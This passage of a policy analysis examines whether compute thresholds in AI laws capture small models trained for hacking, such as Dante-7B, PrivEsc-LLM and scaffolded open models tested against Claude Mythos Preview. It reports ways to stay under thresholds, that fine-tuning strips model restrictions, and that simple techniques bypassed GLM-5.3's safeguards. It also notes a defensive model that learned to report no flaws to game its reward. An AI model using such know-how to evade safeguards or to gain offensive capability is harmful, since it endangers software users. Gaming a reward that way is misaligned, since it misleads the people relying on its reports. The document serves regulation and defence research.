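The July text also lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This is hard to reconcile with another part of the same section, which tells officials to choose the level that best captures dangerous models and to account for advances in algorithms. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler also see good reasons to raise a threshold, for example if models just above it turn out to be harmless or if cheaper computing puts too many small developers over it.

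*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of early December. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before an advanced model is released. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop a frontier model, which could include compute.

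The sponsors' announcements of the two newer bills describe their scope without numerical thresholds. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the subject of SAFE AI as "frontier artificial intelligence". Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Whether the bills cover small cyber models will depend largely on how the final texts define such phrases. If "frontier" keeps the meaning it has in the July bill and in California, these models will not be covered, however strong the regulator's powers are. A definition based on dangerous capabilities could include them, but drafters would again face the problem of defining a technology by its function.

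### Ways around a threshold

Developers can improve a model in several ways that add little or nothing to its training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four of them and suggest how a regulator could adjust the compute count for each.

In the results they reviewed, fine-tuning improved general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once it used 14.4 percent of the original training compute. They therefore proposed that the United States count fine-tuning when it uses more than 15 percent of the original compute. Heim and Koessler would not count it, because it usually adds only about 1 percent to the total and developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The EU AI Act's recitals and the Californian statute both count it.

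This disagreement hardly matters for a small cyber model, because the fine-tuning adds so little to the total. The 15 percent figure also measures general performance, but Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning can have a large effect on narrow tasks. They cite Minerva, a Google model that improved markedly at mathematics after fine-tuning with less than a tenth of the original compute.

The second way is to use an existing model to help train a new one, through distillation or related methods. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. The EU's recitals count the computation for generating synthetic training data, which should include running a teacher model to produce examples. It is less clear whether they count the much larger amount used to train the teacher. A developer can also add parameters to a trained model and continue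 training it, which saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to start again.

The last way is to use more computation when the model runs, by having it reason for longer or make hundreds of attempts at a problem and keeping the best. The scaffold that tests the Japanese router, for example, could try a thousand of a small model's suggestions instead of a handful. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more than the efficient amount of computation at run time can make up for about 100 times less training compute. The substitution can go further in mathematics and coding, but less efficiently, since making up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute takes 100,000 to a million times more computation at run time.

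The table applies these adjustments to the 30-billion-parameter model and counts each saving as training compute the developer would otherwise have needed.

| Adjustment | Adjusted compute | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above the American 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Fine-tuning on 1.5 billion tokens, below the 15 percent minimum | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Model expansion, saving 20 to 76 percent | 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Only at the upper end | No |
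| Distillation, saving a factor of ten | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Heavy run-time computation, saving a factor of 100 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Only the adjustment for run-time computation puts the model above the American threshold, and it would be the hardest to apply. A developer knows how it trained a model but not how much computation each user will later use to run it. If the regulator assumed the maximum, the same factor of 100 would apply to every other model of that size, including one built for translation. The adjustments would make a threshold better at finding models that gained general capability with little training compute, but they would still not identify a model trained to hack.

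The factors are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most come from experiments with other purposes, and they leave some techniques, including scaffolding, for later research. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) thinks scaffolding makes the individual model a poor target for regulation, because powerful systems now combine several models with other software. It is also skeptical of regulating uses, which it thinks can burden developers even more by discouraging customers from adopting their models.

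A government could instead regulate the computation used to run a model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes he surveyed attached any duty to this computation, and he assessed 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting it. Fifteen already had a working commercial basis, mostly at the large companies that host models for customers. But Ansari rated them for that setting, and someone who runs open weights on their own computer has no hosting company to monitor requests or cut off access. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's built-in restrictions.

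## 2025: Small models trained for one offensive task

### Dante-7B

In August 2025 the security company Outflank, which carries out penetration tests and sells tools to other testers, published a hacking model that anyone can run on their own computer. The model, Dante-7B, has seven billion parameters and only writes loaders, small Windows programs that start a penetration tester's remote-control software on a machine. The loaders are meant to do this without setting off Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security product for organisations.

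Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* explains that the company wanted its own model because commercial chatbots often refuse requests about malware and raise privacy and cost concerns. The small open models Outflank had tried weren't good enough for technical work. Outflank put Dante's weights and a demonstration program on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, but did not release the training code.

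Dante's loaders worked without raising any alert in just over 8 percent of attempts. Results improved substantially when Outflank let the model try eight times on each request. If each attempt independently had an 8 percent chance of success, at least one of the eight would succeed about 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.92⁸). The actual rate is probably lower, because attempts at the same request tend to fail for the same reasons. Each attempt costs a fraction of a cent, though, so a user can afford many failures.

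Much larger models did worse. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly matched Dante at writing code that compiled, but fell well behind once the program also had to work and avoid alerts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, which is about a hundred times Dante's size, came next. Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time*, published before the results were presented at the Black Hat security conference, put Claude's success rate below 1 percent and R1's at 1.1 percent.

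These figures come from the developer's own test against one product, which it had also trained the model against. Microsoft can update Defender, and the test didn't measure how Dante would do against other products. The general models in the comparison date from the first half of 2025 and are far weaker than today's. Starting a program unnoticed is only one step in an intrusion, since the attacker still has to get it onto the machine. Still, Outflank showed that a small model could beat much larger ones of its time at a task it had been specially trained for.

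Avery's slides for *Training Specialist Models* put the computing cost of the two training stages at $250 and $1,100. Windows Central reported a slightly higher total of $1,500 to $1,600, plus about three months of Avery's time. Three months of an expert's salary is far more than that, so skilled labour was the main expense. Outflank argues that somebody could train such a model without knowing how to get past the security product themselves. They would still need the expertise to build a reliable test.

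### How much compute Dante needed

According to Avery's slides, the training took 13 hours and then 56 hours on eight H100s, which are Nvidia chips for data centres. An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If it managed 40 percent of that, the total was:

69 hours × 3,600 seconds × 8 chips × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The European threshold of 10²⁵ is about 12,500 times as large as this, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ is about 125,000 times as large. The same eight chips would have to run for about a century to reach the European threshold.

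We can check the assumed speed against a large training run. DeepSeek (2024) reports that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token. By the usual formula, that took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The main run took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That works out to about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, a little below the speed assumed for Dante. A small project is unlikely to use its chips more efficiently than DeepSeek did.

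| Assumed operations per second, per chip | Compute for Dante's training | Times below 10²⁵ | Times below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 3.4 × 10¹⁴ (DeepSeek-V3's speed) | 6.8 × 10²⁰ | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10²⁰ | 12,500 | 125,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (theoretical maximum) | 2 × 10²¹ | 5,000 | 50,000 |

Outflank didn't start from nothing, though. It built Dante on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, describe how they made the Coder models by training the general Qwen2.5 models on another 5.5 trillion tokens, most of them code. The general models had already learned from 18 trillion tokens, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). The base model's training therefore took roughly:

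6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.8 × 10¹³ + 5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Outflank's training added less than a tenth of a percent to this. Even counting all the compute since the start of pretraining, Dante's total is about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Outflank also used about 400 times too little compute to count as the provider of a new model under the European Commission's one-third test.

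### Specialists for attack and defence

Academic groups have since had results similar to Dante's on other security tasks. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model for Linux privilege escalation, in which an intruder with an ordinary account on a machine tries to gain full administrator control. They tested the model ten times on each of 12 machines with known kinds of configuration mistake, and allowed it 20 rounds of issuing commands and reading the results.

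| Model | Success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before the special training | 40.8% |
| PrivEsc-LLM 4B, after it | 93.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |

The final training run cost about $121, not counting data collection, tuning and failed experiments. It used about 53 chip-hours. At the speed assumed for Dante, that is 7.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, a tenth of Dante's total. The finished model fits on a single consumer graphics card. In earlier research on the same machines, a professional penetration tester succeeded about 75 percent of the time, though with different limits on time and tools.

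All eight of the model's failures were on one machine, which had a type of weakness that Normann and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training. The model succeeded in two of ten attempts on that machine, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B succeeded every time. The small model had learned to handle new examples of familiar types of weakness, but it had little general knowledge to apply to an unfamiliar type. The test also didn't require finding any new vulnerability, and every machine had a way in.

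By the time of this test, in spring 2026, a leading general model could do the whole task without special training. Dante's lead over the large models of 2025 therefore doesn't show that specialists have a permanent advantage. The small model in this test was still cheaper and didn't depend on a provider. Normann and colleagues estimate that each success cost about a fifth of a cent, about 83 times less than with Claude. When they allowed only five rounds, the small model also outperformed Claude, with 78.3 percent against 66.7 percent.

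Defenders can use the same approach. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to decide whether a piece of code contains a vulnerability and name the type. It outperformed OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their tests in Python, C/C++ and Java, even though its training data contained no Java. Most of the test code came from the same public collections as the training data. Nie and colleagues filtered these collections themselves and removed overlapping samples, but much of the test code was still similar to what their model had trained on.

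They also ran a more demanding test on five whole software projects from an American government competition, using a scaffold that picked out functions for the model to examine and fetched related code. The model found about as many of the known flaws as the commercial models did and raised fewer false alarms. On one project with 3,347 functions to check, Claude marked 1,834 as vulnerable, far too many for anyone to investigate. The small model did worse on Nginx, a widely used web server, where it sometimes missed flaws that depend on distant parts of the program. The larger models seemed to have prior knowledge of how Nginx worked.

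Nie and colleagues also ran their system on current versions of five popular projects and found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities. They built it for defence, but until the flaws are fixed, a list of them is just as useful to an attacker.

The advantage in this kind of checking appears to have lasted into 2026. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), a specialised defence model running on a single chip beat newer general models at the classification task from VulnLLM-R. Four of the six general models caught at least 95 percent of the vulnerable C functions, but at most 58 percent of their warnings were correct.

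Other evidence that size doesn't matter is weaker than it looks. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) reports no consistent relationship between size and performance for models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model matched the best 32-billion ones. The test paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version, and the model had to label both correctly. The top-scoring models did this for 29 percent of the pairs. Random guessing on each function would get 25 percent, so the result may only show that small and large models were about equally bad at the task.

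### Why narrow training is cheap

The developer of a specialist model gets most of the capabilities it needs from the base model. Dante's base model could already write programs in many languages after Alibaba trained it with about 10²⁴ operations. Outflank only had to specialize it in one kind of program, and it didn't matter if the model got worse at unrelated subjects such as history or cooking.

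A computer can also check whether many security tasks have succeeded. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's good attempts, so the developer needs a way to identify them. For most writing, someone has to judge the results. For privilege escalation, Normann and colleagues placed a secret in a file that only the administrator could read, and counted an attempt as successful if the model reported the secret. The exploit for the Japanese router would be similarly easy to check, because a working exploit opens a command prompt.

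Automatic checking replaces expert human work on each example, which is the largest expense. It also lets a model improve beyond the examples it started with. When it announced the talk, Outflank argued that tasks like these suit small teams and independent researchers, particularly where the large providers restrict them. Large developers concentrate on broad subjects such as mathematics and programming, so a small team can overtake them in an area they neglect.

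But a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Avery told an interviewer that the untrained model might produce a working program once in a thousand attempts, and even that program would not evade anything. Examples from a larger model teach the small one enough of the task to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes.

The method doesn't work for everything. When Nie and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on their defensive model, it began calling vulnerable code safe. They suspect the model learned to report no flaw because that was easier than earning the top score, which required the exact type of flaw as well as a correct warning. They dropped this stage of training. Many other security tasks, such as judging how much a flaw matters to a particular hospital, have no quick test of success. Cheap specialized models are therefore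 most likely for tasks with a clear result that a machine can check thousands of times.

### Does the small model depend on a large one?

A defender of compute thresholds could object that Dante isn't really a low-compute model, because some of its training examples came from DeepSeek R1. Part of its ability therefore depends on the compute used to train R1. On this view, regulators who control the large models also control the source of the small ones.

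For Dante, the numbers don't support this. *LLMs4All* (2025) gives R1 the same dimensions as DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion in use for each token. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so its original training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The further training that turned it into R1 would have had to use twice as much again to reach 10²⁵. Adding up everything gives:

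| Part of the total | Operations |
|---|---|
| Teacher (DeepSeek R1, original training) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Base model (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) | 9.9 × 10²³ |
| Outflank's training of Dante | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

Even on this very strict count, Dante's total is less than half the European threshold and about a twenty-third of the American one. A regulator might more reasonably count only the computation used to produce the examples with R1. At two operations per active parameter per token, generating a billion tokens with R1 would take about 7.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a tenth of the computation used in Dante's own training.

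The result is similar for the defensive model, which Nie and colleagues trained with two teachers, R1 and QwQ-32B. Alibaba built QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, on a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 18 trillion tokens of text. Training both teachers and the student's base model took roughly 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations in total, excluding the teachers' later training. But Nie and colleagues also used examples from o3 to teach their model to use tools on whole projects, and OpenAI has not published o3's training compute. If o3 was above the thresholds, a rule for large models could have reached part of the defensive model's training, for example by requiring OpenAI to watch for customers who collect its output to train hacking tools.

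The objection is therefore right about some specialists, and small models would be worse if nobody had trained larger ones. But the weights of R1 and of DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher that Normann and colleagues used, are public, so these teachers will remain available to anyone who wants to train another specialist.

A student model can outperform its teacher, and a teacher that is mediocre at a task can apparently still be good enough to get the student started. PrivEsc-LLM remained slightly below its teacher, but Dante beat R1 by a wide margin and the defensive model outperformed both of its main teachers. Outflank says it left R1's few successful examples out of the training, so Dante didn't learn to evade Defender by copying R1.

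### Puri's study of small models and misuse

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of RAND, an American research institute, asks how far this problem extends beyond hacking. He treats any model with fewer than 30 billion parameters as low-compute. He collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six general tests, including mathematics and following instructions. The model size needed to average 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year.

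The training compute needed for a given score did not necessarily fall tenfold too, because it depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, and developers often train small models on a great deal of text. Dante's base model was trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 400 per active parameter. Puri also warns that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests, which would exaggerate the trend. None of the six tests measures hacking. Still, smaller models are easier to run on ordinary hardware, which matters more to someone planning to misuse one than how it was trained.

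Puri then estimated the computing needed to run four campaigns, each modelled on past events:

- a fraud against a company with about 1,000 employees, who each receive around ten deceptive emails
- a disinformation campaign on the scale of one that posted about 65,000 messages on Twitter around the Brexit referendum
- the production of about 100,000 fake nude images for blackmail
- phone fraud with a cloned voice that holds a conversation in real time

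Puri measured how much work small text, image and speech models do on one older Nvidia chip, and scaled this up to the size of each campaign. For most campaigns, he estimated that this chip or a high-end Apple desktop processor would be enough, and neither was under export control. Ten of the older chips would have covered even his highest estimates. He did not run the campaigns or show that models of this size would fool enough people for the campaigns to work, although he cites experiments in which small models produced persuasive text and convincing fakes.

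He next considered whether governments could lower their compute limits. He estimated that each of five ordinary uses of AI required more compute than any of the campaigns. If so, a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

His own figures don't quite support this. He gives the number and length of the messages and the size of the models for the two mainly text-based campaigns, so we can estimate their compute at two operations per parameter for each token. The table compares the results with his estimates for ordinary work. It leaves out the extra tenfold margins he allows at each end.

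| Workload | Operations |
|---|---|
| A day of transcription at a 20-seat call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| A day of checking email at a company of 1,000 people | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Deceptive emails to a company of about 1,000 people | 10¹⁵ to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Disinformation campaign on the Brexit scale | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Four hours of object recognition in a self-driving car | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
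| Training a system that recommends products or adverts | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

On these numbers, the campaigns need more computing than the call centre and less than the recommendation system, and overlap with the work in between. Puri's practical conclusion still holds after the correction. No limit on computing could separate these campaigns from ordinary business, because a limit low enough to stop them would also stop protein research and self-driving cars.

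His study is less useful for judging the risk from hacking models because it deals mostly with fraud, disinformation and faked media. The one campaign he classes as a cyberattack relies on deceiving employees, and he assumes the attacker already controls the company email accounts it requires. None of his four campaigns involves finding a vulnerability or writing an exploit. He also measured the computing needed to run models, whereas the thresholds in AI laws count the computing used to train them. For small models that attack software, the results from Outflank and Normann and colleagues are more direct evidence, though each covers only one narrow task.

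## April 2026: Small open models set against Claude Mythos Preview

### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The company reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its main examples included a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both free operating systems. The model had also written an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw without human help, and this exploit gave an outsider full control of any machine running the affected service.

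Anthropic was most worried about Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits, which was one of its main reasons for restricting access. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn a flaw into the building blocks of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack. Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain the same ability and wanted defenders to repair important software first, so it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's later account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

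The restriction could give defenders a head start only if other models couldn't already do the same work. Whether small models can do that work also matters for compute thresholds, which don't cover them.

### AISLE's test on isolated code

The security company AISLE tried to answer it within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, describes how the company took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the code that contained them and gave it to eight cheaper models. Each model got a single request, had no tools and could not run anything. For the FreeBSD flaw, the request also explained what the code did and which data came from the network.

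All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw and rated it serious. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, recovered the full chain of reasoning behind it. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, recovered part of it. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B rated the OpenBSD code safe, although it had analysed the FreeBSD flaw correctly.

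"Small open models" describes this group only loosely. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is closed, DeepSeek R1 is very large, and even GPT-OSS-120b has about 120 billion parameters, though it uses only a minority of them for each token. All eight were general or coding models, unlike Dante-7B, which Outflank trained for one offensive task.

After a reader pointed out that a model biased towards finding flaws may report one in any code it sees, AISLE gave six of the models the FreeBSD code from before and after its repair, testing each model three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable version, but also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs, while R1, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-20b reported a flaw every time they were given the repaired code.

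This weakens the eight-out-of-eight result, since a model that called all code vulnerable would also have passed the first test. Most of the models also worked out the size of the error correctly, so they weren't simply guessing. But anyone relying on them would have spent much of their time investigating flaws that didn't exist.

AISLE has a commercial interest in the outcome. It runs a system that uses models from several companies to find and repair flaws, so Fort's main conclusion, that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model", is also an argument for AISLE's approach. But AISLE published its transcripts and the unfavourable results on repaired code, and Fort acknowledges that the tests didn't show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own.

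### Searching whole codebases

A researcher looking for an unknown flaw doesn't know which part of the code to inspect. Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, describes a scaffold called nano-analyzer that works through a codebase one file at a time. A model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where untrusted data enters. It then receives the briefing in a second request and looks for flaws. Finally, it reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds, in which it can search the rest of the code, and decides whether to keep it. The scaffold never runs the code it examines.

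AISLE used it to scan the roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. After ten hours, hundreds of suspected flaws remained. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with coding assistants and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed at least one, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating a memory error that appeared to be about 26 years old. The whole project, including tests on other code, cost less than $100 in model fees.

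The kernel scan used GPT-5.4 nano, a closed model and the smallest in OpenAI's range at the time. AISLE tested open models only on files it knew contained a flaw. Three of these models were also in the earlier test, so comparing their results on the FreeBSD flaw shows what the scaffold changed.

| Model | Found the flaw in isolated code | Found it in the whole file, with scaffold | Recognised the repair in isolated code | Recognised it in the whole file, with scaffold |
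|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

False alarms fell from four in nine runs to one, while missed flaws rose from none to three. Some of the misses probably occurred because the input was more than 1,600 lines instead of one function. This is still a good tradeoff for a defender scanning thousands of files, because each file takes about a minute and anyone can repeat the scan cheaply.

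AISLE also tried the scaffold on 15 flaws that the company had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the models reliably detected only a handful. Fort expects the method to miss most of these flaws, along with many of the more complex logical errors that AISLE's full system finds.

Semgrep, which sells its own code scanner, gave models much less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) covers three leading closed models, along with DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep classed as open. Semgrep gave each model the whole file containing a flaw and a simple request to find the vulnerability, and repeated this eight times for each flaw. None of the models gave a completely correct answer. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 was the only model to name the right function as its main finding, and it did so twice.

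Results improved when Semgrep supplied only the faulty function. All three closed models then recognised the basic FreeBSD problem in every run, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in seven of eight. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 explained it fully once in eight attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never recognised it. R1 sometimes described the flaw correctly but then concluded that the code was safe.

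Semgrep argued that AISLE's requests had described the flaws so precisely that the models were confirming them rather than discovering them. The objection is fair for AISLE's first test but not for the kernel scan, where nobody had told the model about the flaws it found. Semgrep's test also doesn't show that small models are worse than large ones, because it left out AISLE's smallest models and the large ones failed too. With nano-analyzer, GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw in two of three runs on the FreeBSD file where Opus 4.6 never put the right function first. The scaffold is the most likely explanation, because AISLE had tuned its briefings and instructions for this general type of error.

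It is also unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws than earlier large models. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already examined thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

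### Writing working exploits

Mythos Preview had a much larger lead in exploiting flaws. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. They told each model about the flaw and showed it the repair, so it didn't have to find the flaw itself. The test measures progress through 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers that run from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. A program checks each capability. V8's normal defences stayed on, and each model had up to 300 turns.

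The eight public models in the study could routinely reach the faulty code and crash V8, but almost none got much further. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. GPT-5.5 did so with one, and only when using OpenAI's own scaffold. Cheng and colleagues later reported 21 such successes for Mythos Preview across two versions of the test, while the only other model on the public leaderboard to run its own code had two. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and Lee and Brumley verified the results.

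The gap was smaller on *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 flaws in a wider range of software. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of them and GPT-5.5 for 120. The main test gave models two hours and switched off several standard defences, which may explain part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, produced 15. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them on exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

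AISLE asked its models to explain how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but not to produce a working exploit. Most gave a reasonable outline. It then told them about a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome. None found the same solution. Several proposed others, but AISLE didn't run those, and Fort accepts that Mythos Preview stood apart in this kind of engineering. He thinks the gap would shrink if the smaller models had tools and could test their ideas.

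### How far open models lag

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the best open and closed models. On short security tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, which require long sequences of steps, it was closer to seven months behind. Through most of 2025, the best open models had lagged by six to ten months.

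Open models hadn't yet caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits. That month, the British institute UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 didn't achieve full code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, although it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

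Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

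Researchers outside Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, reached a similar view of GLM-5.3's abilities. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from these fixes to attacks on six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 worth of computing.

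So less than five months after the announcement, an open model could do much of what had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, agreed that GLM-5.3 had crossed that threshold. But he had argued that the world would have coped even if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, and he largely stood by this, though with less confidence, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks in October.

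The closed models kept improving in the meantime. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind them on a combined measure of cyber skill. The average lag on Epoch AI's general index has been about four months since January 2026. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available as open weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June successor to Mythos Preview, on three simulated networks with stronger security. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these closed models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed each time.

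These figures describe the most capable open models, and a small model can be much further behind. Gemma 4 31B succeeded in most of its privilege-escalation attempts in Normann and colleagues' tests without special training, but the test machines had known weaknesses and nothing like V8's defences. Kimi K3 completed no ExploitBench exploits in July, which suggests that a much smaller general model would have had little chance at the time.

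### Training compute and the four tasks

Fort gives active parameter counts for five of the open models that AISLE tested. The table shows their estimated training compute, calculated with the usual formula. The estimate for R1 uses the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained the base model. The other estimates use an assumed 36 trillion tokens per model, twice what Alibaba used for its general Qwen2.5 models.

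| Model | Active parameters | Estimated training compute | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3.6 billion | 7.8 × 10²³ | 463 trillion |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.1 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 327 trillion |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 45 trillion |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 54 trillion |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 52 trillion |

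On these estimates, all five models fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ is at least 14 times the estimate for any of them. The estimates leave out later training, such as reinforcement learning, which can add a good deal of compute for a model built for reasoning. GPT-OSS-120b would need about nine times its estimated compute to reach the European threshold, so the conclusion is fairly safe for both GPT-OSS models. It is less certain for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B, which would need only about 50% more compute to reach it.

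Whether such models are good enough depends on the task.

| Task | Do small models suffice? | Does training compute predict success? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Often for common types of error, with a good scaffold | Weakly |
| Checking suspected flaws | Some do, with a scaffold and human review | Weakly |
| Fixing flaws | Too little evidence to say | Unknown |
| Exploiting flaws | For some narrow tasks, but not for well-defended software in the 2026 tests | Better, but far from reliably |

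More compute helps models find difficult flaws, but models with more compute don't always do better. GPT-OSS-20b outperformed Qwen3 32B on the FreeBSD file, although the latter had roughly nine times as much training compute by the estimates above. On the OpenSSL flaw that AISLE chose for closer testing, the full GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs, while its mini and nano versions each succeeded once.

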